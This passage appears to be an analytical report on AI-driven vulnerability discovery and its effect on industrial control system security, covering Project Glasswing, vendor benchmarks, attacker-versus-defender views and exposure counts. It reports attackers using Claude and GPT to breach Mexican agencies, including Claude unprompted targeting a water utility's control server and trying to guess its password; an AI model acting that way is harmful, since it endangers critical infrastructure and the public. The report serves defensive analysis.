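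Some security specialists doubted the early results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public list of individual findings. In September, the dashboard gave 421 fixed flaws, while the list showed 202. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings.

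Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about severity. Among findings both had rated, Claude classed 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers classed only 51.3 percent that way. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving the same rating in 88 percent of cases. Anthropic notes that maintainers apply rules specific to their projects. A maintainer may know, for instance, that hardly anyone uses the affected feature.

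The 629 patches are the best evidence that the models find real flaws, because maintainers thought those problems worth fixing. That is roughly eight times the 75 patches Anthropic reported in May, although the May figure covered only high and critical flaws and the later one covers every level of severity. The total of nearly 38,000 candidates is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities exist.

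### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, to a limited group of defenders in June 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the model reproduced known vulnerabilities in 85.6 percent of cases on one benchmark, a standard set of test problems. On another, it turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits in 39.5 percent of cases. The benchmarks use different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they fit the Linux researchers' experience that exploiting a flaw is harder than confirming it.

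OpenAI also sells Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in a customer's code and proposes patches. By June it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. Automated checks had classed another 500,000 as fixed, which is weaker evidence than human review.

These totals are much larger than the number of patches from Anthropic's open-source search, but the difference is weak evidence of which company has the better model. OpenAI's customers are repairing their own code, while open-source fixes often depend on volunteers. Anthropic made the same point about its own commercial tool, which customers had used to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI's figures also do not show how many of the findings were serious.

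OpenAI is paying security researchers to help maintainers with the repairs. In five days of work on several open-source projects, they identified hundreds of issues for review and got dozens of patches accepted. Both companies now say repair is the bottleneck, and the delay is likely to be longer in plants that patch only during planned outages.

### Flaws in industrial and embedded products

The clearest industrial example in Anthropic's public list is a high-severity flaw in open62541, a free software library for OPC UA, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Any product built with an affected version of the library may also have the flaw.

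More than a dozen of the public records describe flaws in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. One of these flaws, now patched, would have let an attacker forge digital certificates. If an industrial device relied on an unpatched copy to check who had sent a message, an attacker could in principle use forged certificates to defeat the signing that CISA recommends to operators.

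In October 2026 an AI system found four flaws in EPICS, control software for particle accelerators and other large scientific facilities. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that the search took three hours and forty-nine minutes and that an attacker could reach all four flaws without logging in (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*). Laboratories may leave the software unchanged for years because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments.

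Claroty, a company that sells industrial security products, tested an AI agent on actual firmware. Its researchers had already published three vulnerabilities in refrigeration controllers made by the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. After attackers disrupted refrigeration at French supermarkets in October, the researchers tested how quickly an agent could reproduce the same flaws. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) reports that the agent took half an hour to get from the firmware to root, which is full control of a device. Claroty did not know exactly how the supermarket attackers had got in. The test was also easier than an open-ended search, because the researchers knew that the firmware contained flaws.

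AI has also found vulnerabilities in connected devices outside the control room. Forescout, another security company, used AI to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that manages logins to wireless networks. Forescout's researchers had missed one of them when they analysed the program by hand. Half of the models the company tested could write working exploits without help.

In November 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) described the discovery of flaws in embedded software as a sign of both AI's growing power and critical infrastructure's continuing weaknesses. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Forescout experiment that used generally available models and a limited budget. Flaws in the discontinued devices in that experiment will never get a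 patch, so an operator can only add a compensating control or replace the device.

None of these results involves CISA or a manufacturer crediting AI with finding a new flaw in a PLC's firmware. Roland Lindsey of the security company Finite State, also quoted in The IT Nerd, says that most firmware and software contains serious undetected flaws and that finding them "is now trivial". That may be close to the truth for open-source programs such as EPICS, but it is probably too strong for closed firmware.

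### Why industrial firmware is harder to search

Without the source code, outside researchers have only the compiled firmware, a list of instructions for a processor. Compilation removes the comments and most of the names that help a language model understand a program. A decompiler can turn the instructions back into something resembling source code, but the result is incomplete. Bajaj and colleagues searched closed-source Windows drivers and found that their agents did poorly without a decompiler, and that most of the agents' hypotheses were wrong even with one. The agents made fewer mistakes when the decompiler recovered more information about the data or when a model first gave the functions meaningful names.

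AI can still find problems in some compiled code. In one experiment on Apple software, the researchers forgot to start the decompiler, but the agent still found problems by working from a list of raw processor instructions. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, had to build an entirely new system to search the firmware of medical devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Firmware is also hard to search because of its size. A router's firmware can contain thousands of files, and a flaw may arise from a setting in one file and a program in another. A single agent tends to lose track of what it read earlier before it can connect the two. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let each agent create others to study particular folders, files or functions, and gave them a shared record of their findings. Their system inspected about 2.3 times as many files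 as simpler arrangements of agents. It identified 1,802 vulnerabilities with 71 percent precision, so roughly three in ten of its reports were wrong.

That study used firmware from ordinary connected devices such as routers and cameras, which are often similar to small Linux computers. A PLC may use a less common processor, a specialised operating system and a protocol invented by its manufacturer. Nozomi Networks, which sells expertise in this area, argues that finding flaws in such equipment often requires the physical hardware and knowledge of how it affects the industrial process. Researchers can sometimes emulate a device in software, but this takes considerable work. Otherwise they have to obtain the device itself, and testing on it is slow.

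An agent can avoid part of the problem by looking for open-source components inside the firmware. Bajaj and colleagues had their agents identify these components and check for old versions with known flaws. The agents then searched the published source code for new flaws and checked whether the device used the affected parts. This method could also work on industrial controllers, but it would not find flaws in code that only the manufacturer has.

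### Planted flaws and real ones

*The Offensive Frontier*, published by the US defence contractor Booz Allen in August 2026, compares 18 American and Chinese models at finding flaws in compiled code without its source. The easy task used a small program with a planted flaw, while the hard task used a subtle, previously unknown flaw in a large software library in real use.

Booz Allen reports that American and Chinese models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, scored near the maximum on the planted flaw. Nine leading models scored zero on the real flaw. One analysed the right component correctly but then classified it as safe. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the flaw, and only Claude Mythos 5 analysed it well enough to exploit it.

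Booz Allen combined the two tasks into a vulnerability research score. Mythos scored 74, and the next-best model, Grok-4.5, scored 43. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which did very well at reproducing known vulnerabilities, scored 23. Eight of the 18 models scored zero overall, which is hard to reconcile with the near-maximum results Booz Allen describes for the planted flaw. At most ten models therefore support the claim that most models can find an easy flaw in compiled code.

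The result counts against Schneier's view that Mythos has no advantage, but it rests on a single real flaw. The models also worked without the supporting software that usually improves an agent's performance, so a team that had it might have done better with the weaker models. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since August. The test is still a reason for caution about any score based on planted or known flaws, because people who plant flaws in small programs tend to choose recognisable mistakes, while a flaw that has gone unnoticed through years of use may look like correct code.

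### False reports and the need for validation

An AI model can describe a flaw that does not exist as convincingly as a real one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, received five findings from Mythos. Someone had to investigate all five to learn that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability, according to Garrity.

An agent's vulnerability report can be false even when it comes with a demonstration. When Bajaj and colleagues used agents to search about 25 web applications, the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities and demonstrated each one. A second round of automated checks removed half of the reports. People then examined the rest and still found many false ones. Some of the flaws existed only in the test environment, and one could be triggered only by a developer with the organisation's login credentials. An agent testing a controller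 in a laboratory could also report flaws that would not exist in a plant, where the controller's settings and network connections may differ.

In the same study, an agent examining the firmware of an embedded device reported a flaw in its Bluetooth encryption. The firmware contained blank encryption keys, which would be a serious mistake if the device used them. When the researchers told the agent to validate the finding, it asked them to buy equipment for recording Bluetooth traffic and recommended brands and models. The recordings showed that the device did not encrypt its traffic and never ran the code with the blank keys. The reported flaw did not exist, so the agent withdrew its claim, though the lack of encryption may itself be a weakness.

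The agent had read the code correctly but wrongly assumed that the device used it. It discovered the error only because people had the device and were willing to connect the recording equipment. An outside researcher who wants to check a report about an industrial controller may have to buy the controller first. The manufacturer already has the hardware and the source code, so it can use AI to search its own firmware without the two biggest obstacles outsiders face.

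## Three views of who gains from AI vulnerability discovery

Manufacturers can search their own firmware more easily than outsiders can, but specialists disagree about how much this helps once the equipment is running in a plant. Some think defenders will gain, because manufacturers can find and remove flaws first. Others expect attackers to gain, because plants install patches much more slowly than AI finds flaws. A third group expects finding more flaws to change little for now, because attackers can usually get into a plant without exploiting a flaw, and they need to understand the industrial process to damage it.

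Most of the organisations in this debate sell AI models, monitoring equipment or security services, and they tend to recommend what they sell whichever view they hold. Their commercial interests are therefore a reason for caution but do not show which view is right.

### Defenders gain because manufacturers can search first

Anthropic acted on this view with Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use the model. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describes the project as an emergency coalition formed after Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. If attackers will eventually have similar models, companies have good reason to search the software they maintain before attackers can. The Frontier Model Forum,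 the AI laboratories' industry body, accepts that the same abilities can help both attackers and defenders, and argues that the benefit depends on who controls them.

Dragos joined Glasswing and used Mythos to look for flaws in its own products. It makes a detailed version of the argument in *Refuted by Default*, which describes a "home-field advantage". Even if both sides use the same model, Dragos can give it much better information. An attacker who points a model at Dragos software has the compiled program, the public documentation and guesswork, while Dragos has the source code, the design documents and test copies of the whole system.

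Inside knowledge also helps a company discard false reports. Dragos first lists the defences already in its software, and its AI agents use the list to reject supposed flaws that those defences block. In its largest search, the agents rejected about 79 percent of 2,094 candidates. An attacker would have to work out the defences from outside or waste time on flaws that can't be exploited.

Dragos also argues that repairs last. Once it has removed a flaw, no attacker can find that flaw in the corrected version, however good the attacker's model. The company can also repeat the search whenever a programmer changes the code, at a median cost of about five dollars and in a median time of about eleven minutes. Security specialists have long complained that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all. Dragos thinks cheap, repeated searches have begun to reduce this imbalance.

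Michael Rogers, a former director of the NSA, holds a milder form of this view. In *Exploring Some Nuance on Project Glasswing*, published in a magazine run by the security company Claroty, he describes the project as largely defensive and thinks it does more to level the contest than people realise.

Anthropic has a clear interest in the argument, since it sells both the models and a tool for finding flaws in code. Dragos benefits if customers trust its software, and its experience is only partly relevant to controllers. A PLC manufacturer has the same inside knowledge, but its products last 10 to 15 years. Even if it began shipping controllers with far fewer flaws tomorrow, many older ones would still be running pumps in the late 2030s, and they would be safer only if their owners installed the patches.

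### Attackers gain because repair is slow

Nozomi Networks says that for more than two decades, finding a serious flaw took about as long as fixing one, so an operator that patched on a reasonable schedule could stay ahead of attackers. AI has cut some searches from days of expert work to minutes, but repair takes as long as it did before.

If somebody reported a flaw in the waterworks' controller, the manufacturer would, by Nozomi's account, take weeks to acknowledge the report, more weeks to decide how urgent it is, and weeks or months to test a patch. The plant would then do its own testing and wait for an outage. Nozomi does not think any of these steps are wasteful, because an untested patch could stop the pump. It therefore calls the gap structural and does not expect better tools to close it.

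Nozomi had a smaller version of the problem in its own laboratory, where AI found flaws faster than staff could check them and report them to manufacturers. It then used AI for the checking and paperwork too, which cut the working hours per flaw by about 60 percent. This slightly weakens its argument, because it shows that AI can speed up some of the work that follows discovery, though it does not help a plant that cannot stop its process.

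The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about computer security in general. The National Academies is a scientific advisory body and has no security products to sell. Attackers can use AI to shorten reconnaissance and the search for flaws. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to coordinate several teams and avoid breaking the systems they protect. According to the consultation, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term, but sustained investment could shift the balance towards defenders later.

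A patch can also help attackers. Specialists told Alspach (2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*) that attackers can have an AI model examine a patch for clues to the flaw it removes. This is a serious problem for the claim that a repaired flaw is gone for everyone, because the patch protects plants that install it but may put the others in more danger than before. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that some companies with early access to Mythos work in industrial automation, and it expects "a concentrated wave of critical firmware patches" for devices that cannot go offline. Claroty thinks that the usual routine of finding, ranking and patching flaws breaks down in factories, hospitals and utilities.

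Booz Allen, which sells technology and services to the US government, applies the argument to attacks as a whole. In August 2026 it predicted that within months attackers would be able to find and exploit an unknown flaw during an operation, with little human help. Brad Medairy, who leads its national cyber business, told CyberScoop that intruders who get past the perimeter will move "at machine speed". Booz Allen wants regulators to set binding, sector-specific deadlines for energy, water and other critical services to show that they can contain an AI-assisted intrusion and keep running.

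The same company is less optimistic than Anthropic about Glasswing's early results. *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) treats the roughly 10,000 serious flaws from the project's first month as a backlog that will need several years of investment.

Forescout is more concerned with how operators choose which fixes to postpone. It once advised most organisations that advanced exploits against controllers should probably not be a high priority. It changed this advice after an experiment in which an AI model, with a lot of expert guidance, adapted an exploit from one PLC model to another. Adapting an exploit has usually required specialist work for each new device. If AI takes over more of that work, an attacker could do so for many related PLCs with little effort. Forescout now calls "hard to exploit" a weaker reason for leaving a controller unpatched.

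These companies also sell products that fit their advice, though the advice may still be sound. Nozomi sells the kind of shielding it recommends for unpatched devices. Forescout sells tools for finding and monitoring connected devices, and an operator that heeds its warning will need an accurate list of controllers.

### Discovery changes little for now

Dragos also takes this view. *AI in the Breach*, which Dragos wrote after helping to investigate an AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility, concludes that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". The AI-assisted intrusions Dragos has observed relied on familiar weaknesses, such as poor control of passwords and of routes from the office network into the plant.

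The company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, made a similar argument before the recent models appeared. Cybersecurity Dive quotes him as saying that no attack on an industrial control system had ever used a known vulnerability in one, and that vulnerabilities were probably not among operators' top four priorities. He seems to have meant flaws that were already public. If so, Triton, whose developers used a zero-day, does not contradict him, but his statement is also less relevant to a future in which AI makes zero-days easier to find.

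Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* adds that only a small share of published flaws affect an operator's real risk. A flaw matters most when attackers already use it, can reach the affected device and can gain influence over the process from there. By this standard, 3 percent of the vulnerabilities Dragos analysed in 2025 needed immediate action. On this view, many more AI discoveries would mainly give operators more flaws to sort through. However, if the total doubled and the share stayed at 3 percent, the number of urgent flaws would also double.

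The other part of the case is that an attacker who gets inside still needs process knowledge to tell which changes would damage equipment and which would only set off an alarm. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* dismisses malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants as a poor attempt to generate an industrial weapon with a language model. Making it work would take "easily months of effort", including research into the specific plant. Jimmy Wylie, the Dragos analyst who wrote that assessment, also tried to recreate the FrostyGoop malware with AI assistants. He concluded that AI speeds up the writing of industrial malware but does not reduce the expertise required, according to the trade publication IIoT World. He presented his conclusion at a conference in Miami early in 2026, so it may already understate what newer models can do.

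The Russian security company Kaspersky has a similar impression of recent attacks. Its researchers called many attempts on industrial automation "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The article explains that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but working out which command will wreck a refrigeration system requires knowledge of refrigeration engineering. It argues, however, that attackers have begun to get this knowledge from AI models.

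Doc McConnell, of the device security company Finite State, told Alspach that much of what his firm sees in OT does not require anything novel. He still expects AI to put more utilities within attackers' reach by increasing the number and pace of ordinary attacks on exposed equipment and weak passwords.

Dragos sells monitoring, incident response and information about attackers, so it benefits if operators worry more about known groups than about patching every flaw. Its dismissal of ZionSiphon was unlikely to frighten customers, which makes the dismissal somewhat more credible, but it also contradicted Darktrace, another company that sells industrial security.

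### Organisations that hold parts of two views

Dragos can consistently hold two of these views because they concern different software. As a manufacturer, it believes it can fix flaws in its own code before attackers search it. As an adviser to operators, it believes flaws in controllers seldom decide whether an attack succeeds. When it joined Glasswing, Dragos described Mythos as a new tool for its established research, "not a substitute for it".

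Dragos' statements about the Mexican intrusion are harder to reconcile. It found that AI adds no OT-specific capabilities, but it promotes its full report with the words "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." Both can be true if the model gave the attacker information that specialists already had. Even so, the second statement weakens the claim that the need for OT expertise protects plants. Dragos also observes that far more attackers know how to break into office networks than understand industrial ones, and AI can now direct them towards OT. Its September webinar, *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), presents AI as the fastest change in the history of OT threats.

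Nozomi Networks partly agrees that defenders gain. It expects those who get early access to a model like Mythos, and who know the environments they protect, to be able to act on flaws before attackers do. But it objects that industrial equipment has different protocols and hardware and much tighter limits on repair. Nozomi's *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* also comes close to Dragos's position, arguing that advanced AI does not create a new security problem for industry but lets attackers exploit the existing one more cheaply and quickly.

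Booz Allen differs from the optimists mainly about timing. It expects AI to start shifting the advantage back to defenders within one to two years, since defenders can collect detailed data about their own networks. Medairy and Turner think this should already help, and cite Microsoft's use of AI to find and patch more than 500 vulnerabilities in a few months. But they believe many organisations do not understand their own systems well enough to use the advantage. The forecast covers enterprises in general, and a plant with 15-year-old controllers may well take longer.

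Forescout concedes that attackers still have easier ways to disrupt industrial equipment than the exploit it tested. It advises patching difficult flaws sooner because of where it expects the technology to go.

Victor Wieczorek, who runs offensive security at the consultancy GuidePoint, thinks AI reduces the effort required of both attackers and defenders. Attackers used to have little reason to study equipment that only one target used. He told Alspach that doing so may now take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He also thinks AI makes it practical for security companies to build protection for a system of which only 12 exist in the world, which was rarely worth their time before.

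### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ on four questions of fact. Their proponents have stated some of the answers in the table directly, and the others follow from their reasoning.

| Question | If defenders gain | If attackers gain | If discovery changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attackers need new flaws? | Often enough that removing flaws prevents attacks | They will use more of them as the cost falls | Rarely, because exposed devices and weak passwords are enough |
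| Can AI carry an attack through to equipment? | Perhaps, but manufacturers can close many routes first | Increasingly, with less and less expert help | Not reliably without somebody who understands the process |
| Can plants repair in time? | Yes, at enough plants to matter | No, so they need other protection | They need to hurry only for a small share of flaws |
| Does restricting access to the models buy time? | Yes, and manufacturers can use it to repair their products | Some, but too little for most plants | It makes little difference to attacks that need no new flaw |

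Attackers' need for new flaws may differ between offices and plants. Google testified to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that the intrusions it observes most often begin with an exploit. Dragos emphasises passwords and exposed connections in its account of industrial attacks. The two could be describing different victims, or different stages of the same kind of attack. For example, an intruder might exploit a flaw in an office firewall and then find that the waterworks' controller still has its default password. A count limited to controller flaws would miss the firewall exploit, but including every exploit would exaggerate how much PLC firmware matters.

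An attack on equipment also has several stages: recognising the industrial system on a network, gaining control of it and causing a particular physical effect. AI may be good at some of these long before it can do the rest. Dragos accepts that AI has managed the first. But Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that the new models can guide someone who knows nothing about OT into doing "very dangerous things". If he is right, the need for process knowledge will not protect plants for long. Evidence that AI can recognise an industrial system would not confirm his claim, because Dragos's sceptical analysts already expect AI to do that.

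Nozomi suggests that operators ask how many flaws they could deal with in 90 days if a major manufacturer announced 20 to 30 tomorrow. It counts a flaw as dealt with if the operator has installed a patch or put a verified compensating control in place. Nozomi sets no pass mark, but its argument for speed implies that a plant that dealt with only five would still be exposed through the rest. Dragos might be satisfied with the same plant if those five included every flaw that attackers could reach and use. The two companies therefore seem to disagree about how much repair is necessary as well as how fast it happens.

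Restricting access to the strongest models could delay attackers, but few expect a long delay. The National Academies think such limits are unlikely to last because the technology spreads quickly around the world. Booz Allen points out that US law has little control over foreign and open-weight models, and it wants vetted defenders to have controlled access to advanced capabilities. According to Google's testimony, attackers have already found flaws by combining less sophisticated models with purpose-built software. A delay would also help some defenders more than others. With a six-month head start, a manufacturer could write and test a patch for the waterworks' controller, but a plant that shuts down once a year might not install it until attackers had caught up.

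## Whether attackers need new vulnerabilities

Finding a flaw first protects a plant only if attackers would otherwise have used it. In two operations that became public in 2026, attackers used AI against industrial targets, and both times they tried to exploit known weaknesses, such as poor passwords. Surveys of industrial incidents mostly suggest that attackers use known weaknesses, but they seldom record whether an attacker used a zero-day, so they cannot show how rare zero-day attacks are.

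### The August 2026 warning on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists the most targeted sectors as critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies stress that attackers are also targeting other brands, as the Iranian-affiliated campaigns did.

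The attackers used public scanning services to find internet-exposed controllers that ran outdated software or had weak protection. They got into devices that still had default passwords or almost no login protection, and they were developing exploits for serious vulnerabilities that were already public. AI helped them turn published information about the controllers into scripts and quickly revise them. They disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. Staff at a waterworks might mistake such a script for the program that logs the tank level, although it could also change the controller's logic.

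The agencies judge that the attackers were "likely" carrying out reconnaissance and preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later. They were refining their techniques on particular models and reading data from controllers to learn how each site worked. The advisory warns of safety incidents and damaged equipment, but reports no case of this campaign stopping a process and does not name the attackers.

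The advisory is better evidence of how attackers choose targets than of how much AI helps them. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such scripts, but they do not compare this with the same work done by hand or explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-written.

Siemens refers more cautiously to a "potential active threat" in its own security bulletin and tells customers to update their devices, use strong passwords and disconnect equipment from poorly secured networks. No single patch will solve the problem because the attacks do not depend on a single flaw, according to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. A controller with the latest firmware and a default password would still be easy to break into.

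Robert M. Lee of Dragos said that no attack on an industrial control system had ever used a known vulnerability in one. The campaign may change that, since attackers who write exploits for published Siemens flaws presumably expect to use them. If they do, patching old flaws in controllers will matter more than Lee's remark implied.

### The intrusion in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attackers' materials and published its findings in February and April. It counted nine victim agencies and 195 million stolen identities and tax records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Early coverage, such as Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to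 Breach Mexican Government Systems*, described one unknown hacker working for about a month. Live Science, which also drew on Gambit's later technical report, describes a small group active for two and a half months.

The attackers also entered the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. At Gambit's request, Dragos helped investigate this part of the campaign and examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attackers used Claude for most of the technical work and the GPT models to analyse the data that Claude collected.

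In January 2026 the attackers told Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that passes data between the control systems and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment. Although the attackers had not told it to look for industrial systems and had shown no earlier interest in them, Claude identified the server as a route towards the control system, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. Claude did this within hours of the attackers' entry, and Dragos says the same work usually takes people considerably longer.

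Claude then tried and failed to guess the server's password. Dragos found no further evidence that the attackers had breached the utility's operational technology. The case shows that an AI model can notice an industrial target and start attacking it unprompted, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened if Claude had logged in.

Claude wrote the attackers' 17,000-line main program, but its functions came from publicly available techniques. A second program went from a basic version to professional quality in two days. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of such work to hours. This supports the view that AI currently helps attackers use old methods faster. However, guessing credentials did not get the attackers past the server's login page, the step that mattered most for the water supply. A previously unknown flaw in that page might have let them in.

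### How many devices attackers can reach

Easy routes into industrial control systems matter only if there are enough of them. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from a company that scans the whole internet, reports an average of about 134,000 exposed hosts (devices or computers with their own internet addresses) running industrial control services in early 2026. That was about 4 percent more than in 2024, and more than 40,000 of the hosts were in the United States.

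Bitsight, which also scans the internet, found about 180,000 addresses a month in 2025 that responded to any of 15 industrial protocols. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that growth had levelled off, though the total had earlier seemed likely to pass 200,000. The two companies define and count exposure differently, which at least partly explains why their totals differ. Bitsight's total is much larger than the number of exposed PLCs because it also includes fuel gauges, backup power supplies and systems that manage heating and lighting in buildings.

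Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that vulnerability disclosures and hacking campaigns have made little difference to the amount of important infrastructure online. In *What Refrigerator Hacks Reveal About ICS Exposure*, written after waves of attacks on refrigeration equipment across Europe, Lake (2026) describes industrial systems as perpetually exposed.

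Counts for single manufacturers are much smaller. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) lists 4,148 Rockwell hosts, 4,117 hosts from one Siemens product line and 2,072 Schneider Electric hosts worldwide on 30 July. The day after the August advisory, the scanning company Modat searched for the wider Siemens family that the agencies had named. Modat's *Thousands of Siemens PLCs Are Listening. So Are Threat Actors* (2026) reports 7,435 exposed services in 77 countries, six of which were safety controllers. Ninety-nine of the services were on cloud and hosting networks, where real controllers seldom run, so they may be decoys that researchers use to study attackers.

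Only 362 of the services were in the United States, although the advisory concerned American installations. The number of Siemens controllers there that attackers can reach directly may therefore be in the hundreds. Attackers could reach others through a poorly separated office network, and an internet scan would not find those. Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports Forescout research that suggests this second group is large. A segment is a section of a network that an organisation can separate from the rest, and industrial devices often share theirs with office equipment.

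Even careful counts of the same equipment can disagree by a factor of more than two. After the July attacks on American waterworks, Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, compared several counts of exposed Rockwell devices in the United States:

| Basis of the count | US total |
|---|---|
| Addresses in a scan on 7 April | 3,891 |
| Addresses in a scan by the same company on 30 July | 2,945 |
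| The July addresses, with neighbouring ones merged into single sites | about 1,900 |
| A different search index at one moment, without known decoys | 1,512 |
| That second index over a month | 2,810 |

One site can have several addresses, which makes the number of plants look too high. But about half of the devices in the second index are reachable only some of the time, so a single check misses many of them. Very old controllers use a different protocol and do not appear in most counts. Roughly a third of the hosts are cellular modems with a controller behind them. Cheek, of the security company Flare, estimates that between 1,600 and 2,100 distinct Rockwell installations are reachable at any moment.

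A scan of this kind finds exposed devices, but it does not show whether a device has been compromised, whether it has a good password, or whether it runs a town's only well or a decorative fountain. Still, a few thousand candidates are enough for an attacker who doesn't care which plant they hit. In Braham, one of the Minnesota towns attacked in July, the attackers briefly shut down the well and treatment plant.

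Many of these routes will probably stay open because nobody can identify the owners to warn them. Censys found that about 70 percent of the exposed industrial hosts were on consumer and mobile networks, where the public registration often names only the telephone company. A researcher who finds a pump controller at such an address may have no way to learn which town owns it, though an attacker can target the controller without knowing this.

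### Old and new flaws in the incident data

There seems to be no published figure for the share of industrial incidents that involved a zero-day. The closest substitutes are annual surveys by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In the 2025 survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), 22 percent of 330 professionals said their organisation had suffered an industrial security incident in the past year. Half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, and 38 percent involved ransomware. The survey's incident types do not include zero-days, so an intruder who stole a password and one who exploited an unknown flaw in a firewall would both count as unauthorised access.

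The 2026 survey asked 696 professionals and is more informative about how attackers got in. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports these results:

- 34 percent of respondents confirmed an incident in the past year.
- 31 percent of incidents involved compromised login credentials that the office and the plant shared.
- 24 percent involved an exploited firewall or other edge device, meaning equipment at the boundary of a network.

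Attackers may have exploited zero-days in some of the edge devices and old, unpatched flaws in others. They can also use zero-days in other kinds of software, so the 24 percent is not an upper limit on zero-days. Seven security vendors, including Dragos and Claroty, sponsored the survey.

Two other sources support the view that attackers rarely need new flaws. TXOne's *Threat Landscape and Security Posture*, from a company that sells industrial security products, traces 96 percent of the incidents in its own survey to IT systems. In 40 percent of incidents, industrial systems suffered only collateral damage. SANS Institute's *8 Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* concludes that attackers in 2025 relied on long-standing weaknesses in how companies had built their networks, rather than on anything new. Both findings fit most well-known attacks, though Stuxnet and Triton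 are the main exceptions.

Attackers do exploit flaws in the equipment that separates plants from the internet. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports that industrial ransomware rose 11 percent in the third quarter and links the attacks to flaws in these edge devices. Dragos tracks a group it calls Sylvanite, which breaks into networks and passes its access to other attackers. In May 2025, Sylvanite got into a US utility through a zero-day in mobile device management software, before the manufacturer had a patch. This is direct evidence that attackers use new flaws against utilities, at least in the software around the control system.

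The argument that attackers don't need new vulnerabilities because they have easier ways in is strong for PLC firmware but much weaker for firewalls, remote-access products and office software. AI models have found far more flaws in general-purpose software than in controllers, and a flaw in that software could help someone attack a waterworks even if no model ever found one in a PLC.

### Less skill for the same weaknesses

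For now, AI may matter most by helping more people exploit weaknesses that have existed for years. It can add little to the simplest attacks, such as logging in with a default password and switching off a pump from its display. At the other extreme, an attack like Triton requires knowledge of a rare device and a dangerous process.

AI probably makes the most difference in cases between these extremes. Writing software that communicates with a particular brand of controller used to take an industrial programmer, or at least someone willing to spend weeks with the manuals. If the controller's protocol has no authentication, an attacker with such software doesn't need a new vulnerability. The August advisory describes this kind of work. In Mexico, AI supplied different expertise, the ability to recognise industrial equipment in a network full of office computers.

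A rise in attacks would be consistent with this explanation but would not prove it. The share of organisations reporting incidents to SANS rose from 22 to 34 percent in a year, the largest increase since the survey began. However, the survey had more than twice as many respondents in 2026 as in 2025, and they may have come from different kinds of organisation. The Iranian campaign also gave one group of attackers a political reason to strike, unrelated to AI.

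The stock of old weaknesses also keeps growing, because every flaw published with a patch remains usable on controllers that have not received the patch. The Siemens attackers built scripts from this kind of public information. If AI helps defenders find and publish ten times as many controller flaws, attackers will have ten times as many to try on unpatched equipment. Discovery can therefore increase the risk to some plants even if attackers never find a zero-day themselves.

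### What happens as the easy routes close

If the small waterworks took its controller off the internet, changed the default password and put remote access behind a gateway that checks each user's identity, most opportunistic attackers would move on to the thousands of other weak devices that remain. Their campaigns depend on finding many such devices quickly.

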